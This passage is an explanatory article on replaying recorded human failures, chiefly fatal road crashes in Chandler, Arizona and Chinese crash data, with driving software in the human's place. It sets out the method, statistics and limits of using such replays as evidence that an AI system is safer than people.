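# Replaying Past Human Failures as Evidence That an AI System Is Safer

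## What it means to replay a past human failure with an AI in the human's place

Engineers at Nuro, a company that develops driving software, rebuilt more than 300 real collisions and near-collisions in a simulator and put their software in the place of the driver who had to react. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fractional Collisions* that the software collided a quarter as often as the people had. This is a replay, a rerun of a recorded event with an AI system replacing or assisting the person who took part in it. Researchers also replay missed diagnoses, aircraft accidents and computer break-ins, and some argue from good results that the AI is safer than the people it would replace or help.

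In a replay, researchers choose the cases, reconstruct them, put the AI in the person's place (or alongside the person), run the event forward, and score the outcome.

The cases come from events that somebody happened to record. For road crashes, the sources include police reports, insurers' files, hospital data, specialist investigations, and video and sensor logs from ordinary cars. Nuro used SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, and footage from Nexar dashboard cameras. The case set is the collection of events, together with the rules for including and excluding them. In *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment* (2023), Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues asked anyone running such a study to document both the data and the selection. They belong to P.E.A.R.S., a group of 31 organisations that works on common methods for this kind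 of testing, and they warn that two studies of the same safety system can be impossible to compare if the researchers processed the data differently.

A reconstruction is a model of the past event, built from those records, in which the AI runs. Researchers can digitise the event unchanged or alter it, for instance by using the posted speed limit where nobody measured a car's speed. Wimmer and colleagues also describe generating synthetic cases from statistics about many crashes, rather than from individual events. Synthetic cases are useful for testing, but they are not replays, because no particular person failed in them.

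In a crash between two vehicles, the researchers also have to decide which driver the AI replaces. The initiator is the road user whose unexpected action began the sequence, and the responder is the one who had to react. These labels don't assign legal blame. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason in front of another is the initiator, even if a court might blame the driver behind. Nuro's software took the responder's place.

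A replay can be scored simply by counting collisions, but Roy-Singh and colleagues also use a finer measure. They simulate a human responder with a range of reaction times and braking strengths, calculate the severity of the impact for each, and weight the results by the probability of each reaction. In their worked example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car, and the driver has a 50% chance of avoiding the cyclist, a 30% chance of a minor collision and a 20% chance of a collision that causes injury. Together, the two collision probabilities count as half a collision. Nuro's software cut the risk by 62% on this measure, compared with a 75% fall in the simple count.

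### Three forms of replay

The simplest replay uses a fixed record. For example, a radiologist reads an X-ray as normal, doctors later find a tumour, and researchers give the stored image to an AI. Nothing the AI does can change the image, so the run ends with the AI's reading. The file does not include what the doctors would have done about that reading.

Driving is different because the AI's actions change what happens next. Once the software brakes half a second earlier than the person did, the record no longer shows how the rest of the event would go. Engineers handle this in two ways. In an open-loop simulation, they play the other road users back along their recorded paths. This takes little effort and keeps the real trigger of the conflict, but the other cars will drive straight on even if the AI's car has stopped in front of them. In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users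 are models that react, so the result depends on how realistic the models are. Published reruns of reconstructed accidents typically use exact playback for the other party, according to Roy-Singh and colleagues.

In the remaining form, a person does the task with advice from the AI. Pilots might replay a past accident in a flight simulator with a warning system that the original aircraft lacked, or doctors might work through an old case with an AI's suggestion on the screen. The people in such a study are usually not the ones who failed, so the result depends on their skill and on whether they follow the advice, as well as on whether the advice is right.

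### Two methods that resemble a replay

A related method compares accident rates in real use, such as crashes per million miles for AI-driven cars and for human drivers on similar roads. It does not require reconstructing past accidents, but the AI must already be on the road, and the analyst needs mileage figures, which only some operators publish (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026).

The other related practice is closer to this kind of replay and uses many of the same tools. Companies test driving software with a trained safety driver in the seat, who takes over when something looks wrong. After a takeover, nobody knows whether there would have been a crash, so the company reruns the moment in simulation without the takeover.

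*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) explains how Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, replays moments when a human driver took over from the software. The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. The software receives the sensor data the car recorded and drives on for a few seconds. Engineers then check whether the simulated car overlaps with anyone else's recorded position.

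An overlap between paths in the simulation doesn't always mean there would have been a crash. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is staying put, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In a simulation without the takeover, the car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives straight through it, although a real driver would probably have braked. Wherever paths overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the other party's recorded movement with a model of a human trying to avoid a collision, which has a reaction time and limits on how hard it can brake or swerve. Waymo also ran the software version that was driving on the day, because its engineers had used these same takeovers to improve later versions, and a rerun with the newest software would have made the results look too good.

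Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, almost all of them driven in 2019 with a safety driver aboard. Of these contacts, 18 were real and 29 were simulated, so counting only the real ones would have missed more than half. They also found that over 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because they report that only a tiny fraction of takeovers happen for safety reasons.

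Some of the 29 simulated contacts depend on an assumption about how the other driver would have behaved. Late one night, a car in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo vehicle. In the simulation, the Waymo software braked to a stop and the other car struck it at 29 mph, because the analysts assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not react. If that driver had swerved, the cars might not have collided. Waymo's models return one response to each input. Schwall and colleagues accept that a different reaction time can turn a contact into a miss, and they call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

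A replay tests whether an AI would have prevented a person's failure, while a takeover simulation estimates what harm the AI would have done if a person had not stepped in. A takeover simulation also covers a known number of miles, so engineers can calculate a collision rate, which they can't do from a file of past crashes alone. Nuro reported both kinds of result. Besides replaying the reconstructed crashes, Roy-Singh and colleagues reran their software on 250,000 miles of recordings from the company's own test cars. Using a weighted measure, they estimated that conflicts the software started would have led to 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 collisions with property damage.

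### Why severe harms push researchers towards replays

Human drivers cause very few deaths per mile, so it is hard to learn whether an AI driver causes fewer by letting it drive and counting. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and the 32,719 road deaths in 2013 amounted to 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to show that an AI does better.

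Start with a car that never kills anyone. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the AI is no worse than people, n has to be so large that a driver with the human death rate would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F)

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For any rare harm, n is roughly three divided by the harm's rate, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. If doctors make a certain fatal error once in 10,000 cases, an AI would need about 30,000 cases without that error to show, at the same confidence, that it does no worse.

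A real fleet will have some deaths, and then the task is to tell two rates apart. Write H for the human rate and A for the AI's. The miles needed are

n = A × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − A))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For an AI that is 20% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock get a little over 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same hundred cars. The reason is easiest to see in deaths. Over that distance human drivers would kill about 124 people and the AI about 99. Chance alone moves a count of 99 up or down by about ten, so a gap of 25 only just stands clear of the noise. Cut the distance to 5 billion miles and the test would miss the improvement half the time. If the AI were only 5% safer, the answer would be 215 billion miles.

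These figures depend heavily on how much better the AI is. For an AI that halves the death rate the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, but that result would rest on some six deaths, and the formula uses a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock reserve for counts above 30. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this objection to the RAND estimate and to similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, all of them in the billions of miles. The human rate moves too. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, which would bring 11.3 billion miles down to about 9.2 billion. Pulling the other way, the journal version of the RAND study, *Driving to safety*, adds that developers will keep changing the software during the test, so that the early miles describe a car that no longer exists. (It also discloses that Kalra's spouse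 was then a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project.)

Counting works for more common harms. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and showing a 20% improvement in that rate takes 161 million miles. Waymo has driven more than that. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts its driverless total at 271 million miles. But that is only about a fortieth of the 11 billion needed for deaths. At the national rates above, human drivers would have killed three or four people over 271 million miles, far too few for a fine comparison. Waymo, which had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026, publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because it has not yet driven enough miles. It points instead to other evidence, including its rerun of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona.

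Replaying past crashes is appealing because it saves time. At the 2013 US fatality rate, 50 road deaths correspond to about 4.6 billion miles of driving, but a simulator can replay the crashes that caused them in an afternoon. Kalra and Paddock listed simulation among the methods developers would need, though they expected uncertainty to remain.

### The argument in five premises

Developers use replays in this way, usually alongside other evidence. When Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a human driver, it cited its reconstruction of fatal crashes, along with its road data and other tests, as evidence that its software can reduce injuries and deaths. Inferring "the AI is safer" from "the AI did well in the replay" requires five premises.

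1. The cases represent the harms that matter. The case set has to resemble the accidents, missed diagnoses or breaches that people want to prevent, in kind and in proportion.
2. The AI adds no failures elsewhere that outweigh the gain. An AI-specific failure is one in a situation that people normally handle without harm, and such situations do not appear in a file of human failures.
3. The AI beats a suitable human comparator. The comparator is the human performance against which the researchers judge the AI: the person who failed, another person, or a model of a competent one.
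4. The reconstruction is faithful. Fidelity here means a close match to reality in the respects that decide the outcome, such as when a pedestrian came into view or how much grip the road had.
5. The AI, the other people and the world would have behaved as modelled. This covers everything after the point where the AI departs from what the person did.

Conclusion: the AI is safer.

The fourth and fifth premises together imply that the AI would have avoided harm in these particular past events. The third allows a comparison with people, since avoiding a crash is an advantage only if a suitable human would have had it. The first and second extend the result from recorded failures to actual use on the road, in the clinic or on the network, where the AI will also meet all the situations in which nobody failed. The fourth and fifth premises can fail separately, though they are easy to confuse.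 A simulator might reproduce a junction to the centimetre and still have the other driver brake when the real one would have frozen.

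## The fatal crashes of Chandler, Arizona, rerun with a driverless car

The fullest published replay comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in Chandler, a city of 65 square miles in the Phoenix area. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) hired engineers to reconstruct ten years of fatal crashes in the city, then ran Waymo's software in place of one driver at a time. All six authors worked for Waymo. They tested the newest software intended for the taxis as of February 2021.

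### From 107 crashes to 91 roles

The researchers chose a single city because of the software's operating domain, meaning the places, roads and conditions it is designed for. A national database records many more deaths, but a large share of them happened on roads that Waymo's taxis don't use, and there is no widely accepted way to adjust such a database to match one city. The mix of crashes also differs from place to place. Fatal crashes around Phoenix involve pedestrians, cyclists or animals more often than those in the rest of the country, and involve a single vehicle less often. Chandler has more collisions between crossing vehicles than its neighbours. However, a single city supplies few cases.

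State records listed 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. The researchers stopped at 2017 because later files might have been incomplete, according to *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo's announcement of the results. They requested police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements and data from the cars' own recorders, and received usable material on 92 crashes. They dropped one of these because the road had changed too much, which left 91.

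From this point they counted roles rather than crashes, with at most two roles in each crash. The 91 crashes had 166 of them. Waymo's software drives a passenger car, so it could not stand in for 29 motorcyclists, 17 pedestrians, 4 cyclists, 4 drivers of heavy vehicles or 2 drivers who were towing trailers. The researchers removed another 19 roles because Waymo had no valid map of the driver's route (it led into a private driveway, for instance) or because the speed limit was above 45 mph, the highest at which the taxis then ran without a human driver. That left 91 roles in 72 crashes. (It is a coincidence that the number 91 appears twice.)

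Under these rules, the software could not replace some people, including motorcyclists, but their crashes could still count. If a car and a motorcycle collided, the software could replace the car's driver. The study excluded crashes involving only a motorcyclist because there was nobody the software could replace. The final set covers about two-thirds of the city's fatal crashes, all on roads with limits of 45 mph or less. The exclusions are reasonable for a claim about Waymo's taxi service in 2021, but the remaining crashes would be a poor basis for a claim about road deaths in general.

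### Who began the crash, and who had to react

Scanlon and colleagues sorted the drivers into initiators and responders. A driver who turned left across oncoming traffic, for instance, was the initiator, even if the oncoming driver had been speeding.

Waymo can rerun a crash between two cars twice, with its software replacing a different driver each time. In one crash that Waymo describes, a speeding driver ran a red light and collided with a car crossing on green. When the software replaces the speeding driver, it keeps to the speed limit and stops at the light. When it replaces the other driver, it approaches on green, predicts that the speeding car won't stop, and slows until that car has passed.

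The researchers separately measured two ways of staying out of a crash. Conflict avoidance is ordinary careful driving that keeps a car out of dangerous situations, such as leaving a safe gap or slowing early for a car that is edging out of a side road. Collision avoidance is emergency braking or steering once the danger has arrived. They counted a maneuver as collision avoidance if the car braked harder than 0.5 g, which takes about 11 mph off its speed every second, or turned faster than 8.3 degrees per second. They took both thresholds from data recorders in cars that had crashed at real intersections.

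### Putting the software on course for the same crash

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes. Its staff did not know how the software worked, what the reconstructions were for, or that Waymo would run the simulations, so they had no reason to resolve an uncertain speed or distance in the software's favour. They worked out how each party moved before the impact and, where the evidence allowed, what the traffic lights showed. Waymo then placed each reconstruction on its three-dimensional map of the street, which included trees, poles and buildings. It used this to simulate what the car's sensors would have detected.

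Replacing the driver creates a timing problem. Suppose the responder was doing 60 mph on a 40 mph road when another car ran a stop sign. Five seconds before the impact, the responder was 440 feet from the crossing point. Waymo's software does not exceed the speed limit, so it would take seven and a half seconds to cover that distance, and the other car would already be gone. The simulation would show no crash, even though the software would not have had to react to anything.

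Scanlon and colleagues developed an alignment procedure to prevent this. It has six steps:

1. Load the reconstruction into the simulator.
2. Find where the human driver was during any attempt to brake or swerve.
3. Project the driver's earlier movement forward as if the other vehicle were not there.
4. Find the place and moment at which the two vehicles would meet if neither driver reacted.
5. Run the software without the other vehicle, and adjust the timing so that the two would still meet.
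6. Start the software far enough back that the other vehicle is outside its sensor range, then run the simulation with both vehicles present.

In the example, this would put the software about 290 feet from the crossing point five seconds before the impact, rather than 440.

The simulation therefore estimates how the software would perform if it came across the same situation, not what would have happened on the day of the crash. A driver who kept to the limit that day might never have encountered the other car and might have met different traffic. The software gets no credit for being somewhere else, but it does benefit from arriving at a legal speed. The researchers note that a responder's speeding may also have affected the initiator, for example by making a gap in the traffic look longer than it was. Some of these conflicts might never have arisen if the approaching car had been slower.

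The procedure differed for some initiators. When a driver had run a red light, the researchers gave the software a green light while they worked out the timing, then changed it back to red for the actual run. When a driver had drifted out of a lane or lost control, they matched the moment when the drift or loss of control began.

The simulated driver of the other vehicle never reacts, even if the real driver braked or swerved. This generally makes a crash harder to avoid, so the researchers regard it as a conservative assumption. They also made conservative assumptions about traffic lights. If a light had changed from red to green as the driver approached, they kept it green throughout, so the software arrived faster and had less time to react. If they did not know when a light had turned amber, they tried the possible times at half-second intervals. If any of these led to a collision, they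 reported the collision with the highest predicted injury.

The software and the simulator can vary slightly between runs, so the researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result. No case produced a crash in one run and a miss in another. But all five runs used the same reconstruction, so their agreement does not rule out an error in the speeds or positions taken from a police file.

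When a simulated crash still happened, the researchers used the speed and angle of the impact to estimate the risk of a serious injury, defined as level 3 or above on a standard six-level scale. They calculated this risk for each party and used the higher figure. A crash counted as mitigated if the risk was lower than in the original, and as exacerbated if it was higher. They did not estimate the risk of death, which depends heavily on factors such as the victim's prior health.

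### What happened in the 91 runs

The software avoided the crash in all 52 runs in which it replaced the initiator. In the 39 runs in which it replaced the responder, it avoided 32 crashes (82%), mitigated 4 (10%), left 3 unchanged (8%) and made none worse.

| Type of crash | Initiator runs (all avoided) | Responder runs | Result as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 | 21 | 17 avoided, 4 mitigated |
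| Pedestrian | 6 | 10 | 10 avoided |
| Single vehicle | 6 | 0 | none |
| Front-to-rear | 2 | 3 | 3 unchanged |
| Cyclist | 1 | 3 | 3 avoided |
| Head-on | 1 | 2 | 2 avoided |
| Total | 52 | 39 | 32 avoided, 4 mitigated, 3 unchanged |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind. The car was waiting at a red light in one, pulling away from a light in another, and travelling at a steady speed in the third. Any driver in front could have done little to prevent these crashes.

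None of the 52 initiator runs required an emergency manoeuvre. As responder, the software avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them (62.5%) through ordinary driving and 12 through hard braking or steering.

With only 39 responder runs, the share of crashes avoided is uncertain. If those runs are a fair sample of the situations a taxi fleet would meet, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 67% to 91%. The interval accounts only for chance in which crashes occurred, and it assumes that every simulated outcome is correct.

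All four mitigated crashes involved another driver turning left across the path of the software's car. In the second, that driver came from the opposite direction. The human responder hit the turning car at 51 mph, with a 29% risk of serious injury according to the injury model. Waymo's software also hit it, but at 29 mph, which reduced the risk to 12%.

Part of this improvement came from keeping to the speed limit. Every road in the study had a limit of 45 mph or less, so the human driver was still going at least 6 mph too fast at the moment of impact. The software would have been going more slowly even without braking, and braking cut its speed by up to another 16 mph. A crash with a 12% risk of serious injury is still a bad crash, though, and the software had too little time to avoid it because the other car turned in front of it at the last moment.

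The benefit varied widely among the other three mitigated crashes. In one, the software reduced the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, a motorcyclist turned across its path, and it reduced the speed only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. Adding up the risks for all four gives an expected 1.17 crashes with a serious injury for the original drivers and 0.63 for the software. Waymo announced that its software had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which it was struck from behind. This is accurate, but it groups the motorcyclist's crash with those the software avoided entirely.

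### Why a perfect score as initiator was likely

In the 52 initiator runs, replacing the driver with software removed the cause of the crash. The original driver had run a red light in 13 of them, and the software was already designed to obey red lights. In another 10, the driver had drifted out of the lane or lost control. Drivers do this when they are drunk, distracted or falling asleep, and the simulation included nothing that would have had a similar effect on the software. It also assumed that the software's sensors always performed at their average level.

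The remaining 29 runs required more of the software. In 24, it had to judge a gap in the traffic to cross or turn at an intersection without a signal to protect it. It also had to stop behind stationary cars, give way to pedestrians and, in one case, not drive off with a skateboarder holding on to the back of the car. Getting all of these right is some evidence of good judgement, but a very timid driver would do just as well, because a car that never pulled out would never cause this kind of crash.

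Even taken at face value, 52 runs without a crash can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 6%. This figure comes from the rule of three, which also gave the mileage needed to compare death rates.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, got a similar result. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) describes the company's replay of fatal crashes involving heavy trucks between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's software could have been driving the vehicle that began the crash, and the company concluded that the software would have prevented all 29. Beuse gives no figures for trucks in the responder's role. A test on which two developers both score 100% is of little use for telling which system is better.

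An initiator replay also can't reveal failures specific to the AI. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that simulating collisions caused by people is "not sufficient by itself for demonstrating safety readiness" and that their results should not be read as a complete estimate of the software's effect on safety. Waymo uses other methods to look for crashes the software might cause, including hazard analysis, billions of miles of simulated driving, and road tests with trained operators.

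### Why the responder's role is a harder test

When the software replaces the responder, somebody else still runs the light or steps into the road, and the software has to detect the danger in time. It avoided all 11 crashes in which another driver ran a red light, but only 5 of the 9 in which a driver turned left across its path as it went straight ahead.

Some of these results could easily have been different. The researchers say that the software avoided several intersection crashes by small margins, and that slightly different conditions might have turned some of the mitigated crashes into misses. A little sensor noise or a small change in a vehicle's position could be enough to change the outcome.

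The 20 crashes that the software avoided without an emergency manoeuvre are less sensitive to such changes, because it began to respond early. They also suggest that many of the original responders missed a chance to slow down. Scanlon and colleagues say this may be because the drivers weren't paying attention or because the reconstructions are wrong. The records rarely showed other traffic, so a pedestrian who was hidden behind a van in real life might have been in plain view of the software.

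The first explanation has some support. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that police recorded many of the drivers in these crashes as impaired, which makes them a low standard for comparison. When the researchers ran a model of an attentive driver through the 16 conflicts that called for emergency action, the model avoided a collision in 10 of them and the software in 12.

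These crashes may also become less useful as a test the more they are used. Waymo considers any collision it learns of for its library of test scenarios, which helps its engineers find weaknesses. But Scanlon and colleagues warn that judging the software by the Chandler crashes alone would risk fitting its design to those crashes. A later version could then do better on them without handling new ones any better.

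### A larger replay in China, with a lower score

In 2024, researchers in China published a replay of 453 crashes using Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They substituted Apollo for each of the 596 passenger-car drivers involved. It avoided the crash in 363 runs, or 61%, and reduced the injuries in the other 233.

In these remaining crashes, Apollo had broken no traffic rules and was reacting to a human driver's abnormal behaviour, which makes it the responder in Waymo's terms. The researchers identified seven kinds of situation in which it could not avoid a crash. They did not give separate success rates for the two roles, but since all the failures came when Apollo was responding, its success rate as responder must have been below the overall 61%. Combining the roles also makes Waymo's overall rate of 92% (84 of 91 crashes avoided) higher than its rate as responder.

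The Chinese researchers worked from video recorded before each crash, whereas Waymo's contractors relied mainly on police files. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, who was the first author of the Apollo replay, explains how to get a car's speed from such a recording. The researcher finds two landmarks a known distance apart and counts the video frames that the car takes to pass between them:

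v = Δl / (n × t), with t = 1 / frame rate

Here Δl is the distance, n is the number of frames and t is the time between frames. If a car covers 10 metres in 15 frames of video recorded at 25 frames a second, it takes 0.6 seconds and its speed is 16.7 metres per second, or 60 km/h. Video can therefore provide a measured speed where a police file might contain only a witness's impression or the length of a skid mark.

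We can't conclude from 92% and 61% that Waymo's software was the safer driver, because the two sets of crashes differed. The Chandler crashes were all fatal, and the road was dry in every case where police recorded its condition. The Chinese database includes more bad weather. Of the 143 two-car crashes that Zhou drew from it for the later study, 45 happened on wet, waterlogged or icy roads. The simulators and the rules for choosing cases were also different, a difficulty Wimmer and colleagues had warned about.

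The starting position may matter as much as any of these. Waymo let its software settle into its own way of driving before the other vehicle appeared. In the later study, Zhou instead brought Apollo to a fixed speed and distance behind another car, using values from real crashes, then had that car slow down. The tightest combination put Apollo 13.5 metres behind at 16.5 metres per second, a gap of about 0.8 seconds. In 11,000 randomly chosen combinations, Apollo ran into the car ahead 4.4% of the time. Waymo's software avoided both Chandler crashes in which it replaced a driver who had rear-ended another vehicle, but it could choose its own following distance.

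## What a file of human failures leaves out

Every case in Waymo's Chandler replay ended in a death, and every case in the Apollo replay ended in a crash. To judge whether an AI is safer, researchers also need to know how it performs when a person would have avoided harm, which is nearly all the time. Two of the five premises depend on this: that the replayed cases represent the harms that matter, and that the AI doesn't add failures elsewhere that outweigh the gain.

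### The row that a replay cannot fill

Suppose a person and an AI each face the same situation, such as a busy junction, a patient with chest pain or a warning light in a cockpit. There are four possible results.

| | AI succeeds | AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human fails | The AI prevents a harm | Both fail |
| Human succeeds | No harm either way | The AI causes a new harm |

A replay of past failures provides figures for the top row only. The AI's total risk is the sum of the right-hand column:

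P(AI fails) = P(AI fails and human fails) + P(AI fails and human succeeds)

Dividing everything by the human's risk gives the AI's risk relative to the human's:

P(AI fails) / P(human fails) = P(AI fails | human failed) + P(AI fails and human succeeds) / P(human fails)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the term before the plus sign is the share of human failures that the AI repeats. The term after the plus sign is the number of AI-specific failures per human failure. A replay estimates the first term but contains no information about the second. The AI is safer if the sum is below 1.

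Take a million encounters in which people fail 10 times. An AI avoids all 10 of those failures but fails in 12 other encounters.

| | AI succeeds | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fails | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Human succeeds | 999,978 | 12 | 999,990 |

This AI scores 100% in the replay, but its relative risk is 0 + 12/10 = 1.2, so it is 20% more dangerous than the people it would replace.

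The rarer human failures are, the fewer new failures an AI can introduce and still be safer than people. In this example, it has to fail in fewer than 10 of the 999,990 encounters that people handle safely, or about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, researchers would need to observe about 300,000 ordinary encounters without a failure to claim this with 95% confidence. Adding more past failures to the case set would not reduce the number of ordinary encounters needed.

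Even the share of repeated failures is uncertain when the case set is small. The Chandler results are compatible with a share of up to about 6% for the initiator's role and from 9% to 33% for the responder's.

The formula counts all failures equally, but an AI that prevented 10 deaths and caused 12 dented bumpers would be a great improvement. In practice, each failure therefore needs a weight for its severity. Weights don't remove the problem, though, because nobody can assign a weight to failures that the case set doesn't contain.

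### The argument from "94% human error"

Carmakers, developers and officials have often argued, without replaying any crashes, that human error causes 94% of them, so removing the human driver should prevent most crashes.

The figure comes from investigators who examined 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007. In a 2015 brief for the US road safety agency, Santokh Singh reported that they had assigned the "critical reason" to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes. The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events leading to a crash, and Singh warned readers not to take it for the cause. If a driver brakes late on a badly lit bend, the critical reason may be the late braking, although a street lamp might also have prevented the crash.

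The share of crashes that involve a driver's error also doesn't show what share an AI would avoid. That depends on what kinds of errors the drivers made and whether the AI would make the same ones.

In 2020, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, tried to estimate that share by sorting the driver errors in the same survey of crashes by type. They assumed that a self-driving car would detect everything it needed to and would prevent the crashes that involve drunk, ill or sleeping drivers. Failures of perception alone accounted for 24% of crashes, and incapacitated drivers were involved in another 10%, so about a third of crashes would be avoided. The rest involved other errors, such as misjudging what someone else would do, driving too fast for the conditions, or swerving badly. Planning and decision errors, which include speeding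 and illegal manoeuvres, played a part in about 40% of crashes.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group whose members include developers of self-driving cars, objected to this assumption because these cars obey speed limits and traffic laws by design. It argued that the cars could avoid about 72% of crashes, based on the institute's own figures.

This objection is fair, and the Chandler replay gives it some support, since part of the software's advantage there came from obeying speed limits and red lights. But the IIHS researchers had argued that designers would have to choose caution deliberately, even when a passenger was in a hurry, and that better sensors alone would not make cars cautious. They had not said that two-thirds of crashes were unavoidable.

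In the formula's terms, the dispute is about what share of human failures the AI would repeat. That share is 6% if the AI avoids every crash with a driver-related critical reason, 28% on the industry group's figure and 66% on the institute's. None of these figures includes crashes that a human driver would have avoided and the AI would not, so even the institute's cautious-sounding estimate is not a lower limit on the benefit.

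### What pilots do on the flights that nobody investigates

Aviation has its own version of the 94% figure, with investigators implicating human error in up to 80% of accidents. Some people have used this to argue for removing pilots. When Uber was planning flying taxis in 2016, it named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators should move to full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) objected in a NASA report, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, that this argument assumes pilots make flying less safe. They wrote that any estimate of how safe an autonomous aircraft would be is "incomplete and inherently suspect" unless we know how people contribute to safety.

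A file of human failures leaves out the problems that people handled successfully. One NASA report gives a figure for these in aviation. On about 20% of flights, something on the aircraft malfunctions and the crew has to step in, and in most cases the crew recovers seamlessly. Holbrook and Null, also writing for NASA, explain that this figure comes from observers who watched crews on normal flights.

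In *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, a NASA presentation, Barshi (2025) turned these percentages into counts. Airlines worldwide made 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, that is about 310 accidents. If crews dealt with a malfunction on 20% of the safe flights, that is about 48.8 million flights. Barshi labelled the 310 "frequently studied" and the 48.8 million "rarely recognized".

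An automated system that would have avoided all 310 accidents would get a perfect score in a replay, but it would also have had to deal with the 48.8 million malfunctions. If it turned one in 157,000 of them into an accident, it would have caused as many accidents as it avoided. If it handled 99.999% of them safely, it would still have caused 488 accidents, more than the original 310.

These numbers are rough. Many malfunctions are minor, and a flight would usually survive a poor response to one, so 48.8 million is not a count of accidents that pilots prevented. The 80% is an upper figure for civil and military flying combined, but Barshi applied it to airliners. The true break-even point could easily be ten or a hundred times less strict, and replaying 310 accidents would still fall far short of showing that a system meets it.

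Some of what pilots do well doesn't involve a malfunction. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% stayed fully within the published limits for height and position on the arrival route. Some of the other crews may have been steering around storms, but the flight tracks alone can't show why they deviated. An AI that always followed the published route would differ from human practice on most arrivals, and an accident file would give little evidence of whether this was an improvement.

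### Failures that come with the AI

Driverless cars have already failed in situations that a replay of past human crashes would not contain. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, then counted 19 times in a few months that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses, including some after the company had updated its software. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation, and Waymo recalled the software in December 2025.

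Waymo's illegal passes of stopped school buses in Austin caused no reported injuries, so a file of fatal or injury crashes would not include them. People do this too, and these counts alone do not show that Waymo's cars do it more often. But the Austin passes show that a system with an excellent replay result can have a fault that its developer learns about from a school district.

Waymo's driverless cars have also had trouble with closed roads. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, and was still running on city streets a week later. By 30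 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops.

AI-specific failures can come in clusters because every car in a fleet runs much the same program. If one car misreads a row of cones and enters a closure, several others may do the same, whereas a human driver who misreads the cones is usually the only one. Clustering makes it harder to estimate from a sample how often these failures happen, because the usual formulas for confidence assume that each failure is independent.

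The industry's best reply comes from actual use. A crash rate on real roads includes both the human failures that the AI repeats and the new ones it introduces. Fortune also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is a relative risk of 0.18, with AI-specific failures included. On the roads and in the period covered, Waymo's new failures have not come close to cancelling the reduction in injury crashes. But nobody could have drawn this conclusion from the Chandler replay, and it doesn't yet extend to deaths.

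### Which failures get into the file

A case set can also misrepresent human failures. An event can be replayed only if somebody recorded it, and the rules for recording usually favour events that caused serious harm.

The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) is one of the databases engineers use most for this work. Its investigators reconstruct crashes around Dresden and Hanover in detail, but only if someone was injured. An older American estimate is that 70 to 75% of rear-end crashes damage only the vehicles. If the same is true in Germany, GIDAS leaves out most rear-end crashes.

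In *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the effect. They took 103 real rear-end crashes from GIDAS, removed any evasive action by the following driver, and substituted a simulated driver who could look away from the road, follow too closely, brake too gently or fall asleep. Repeated runs produced thousands of simulated crashes of every severity.

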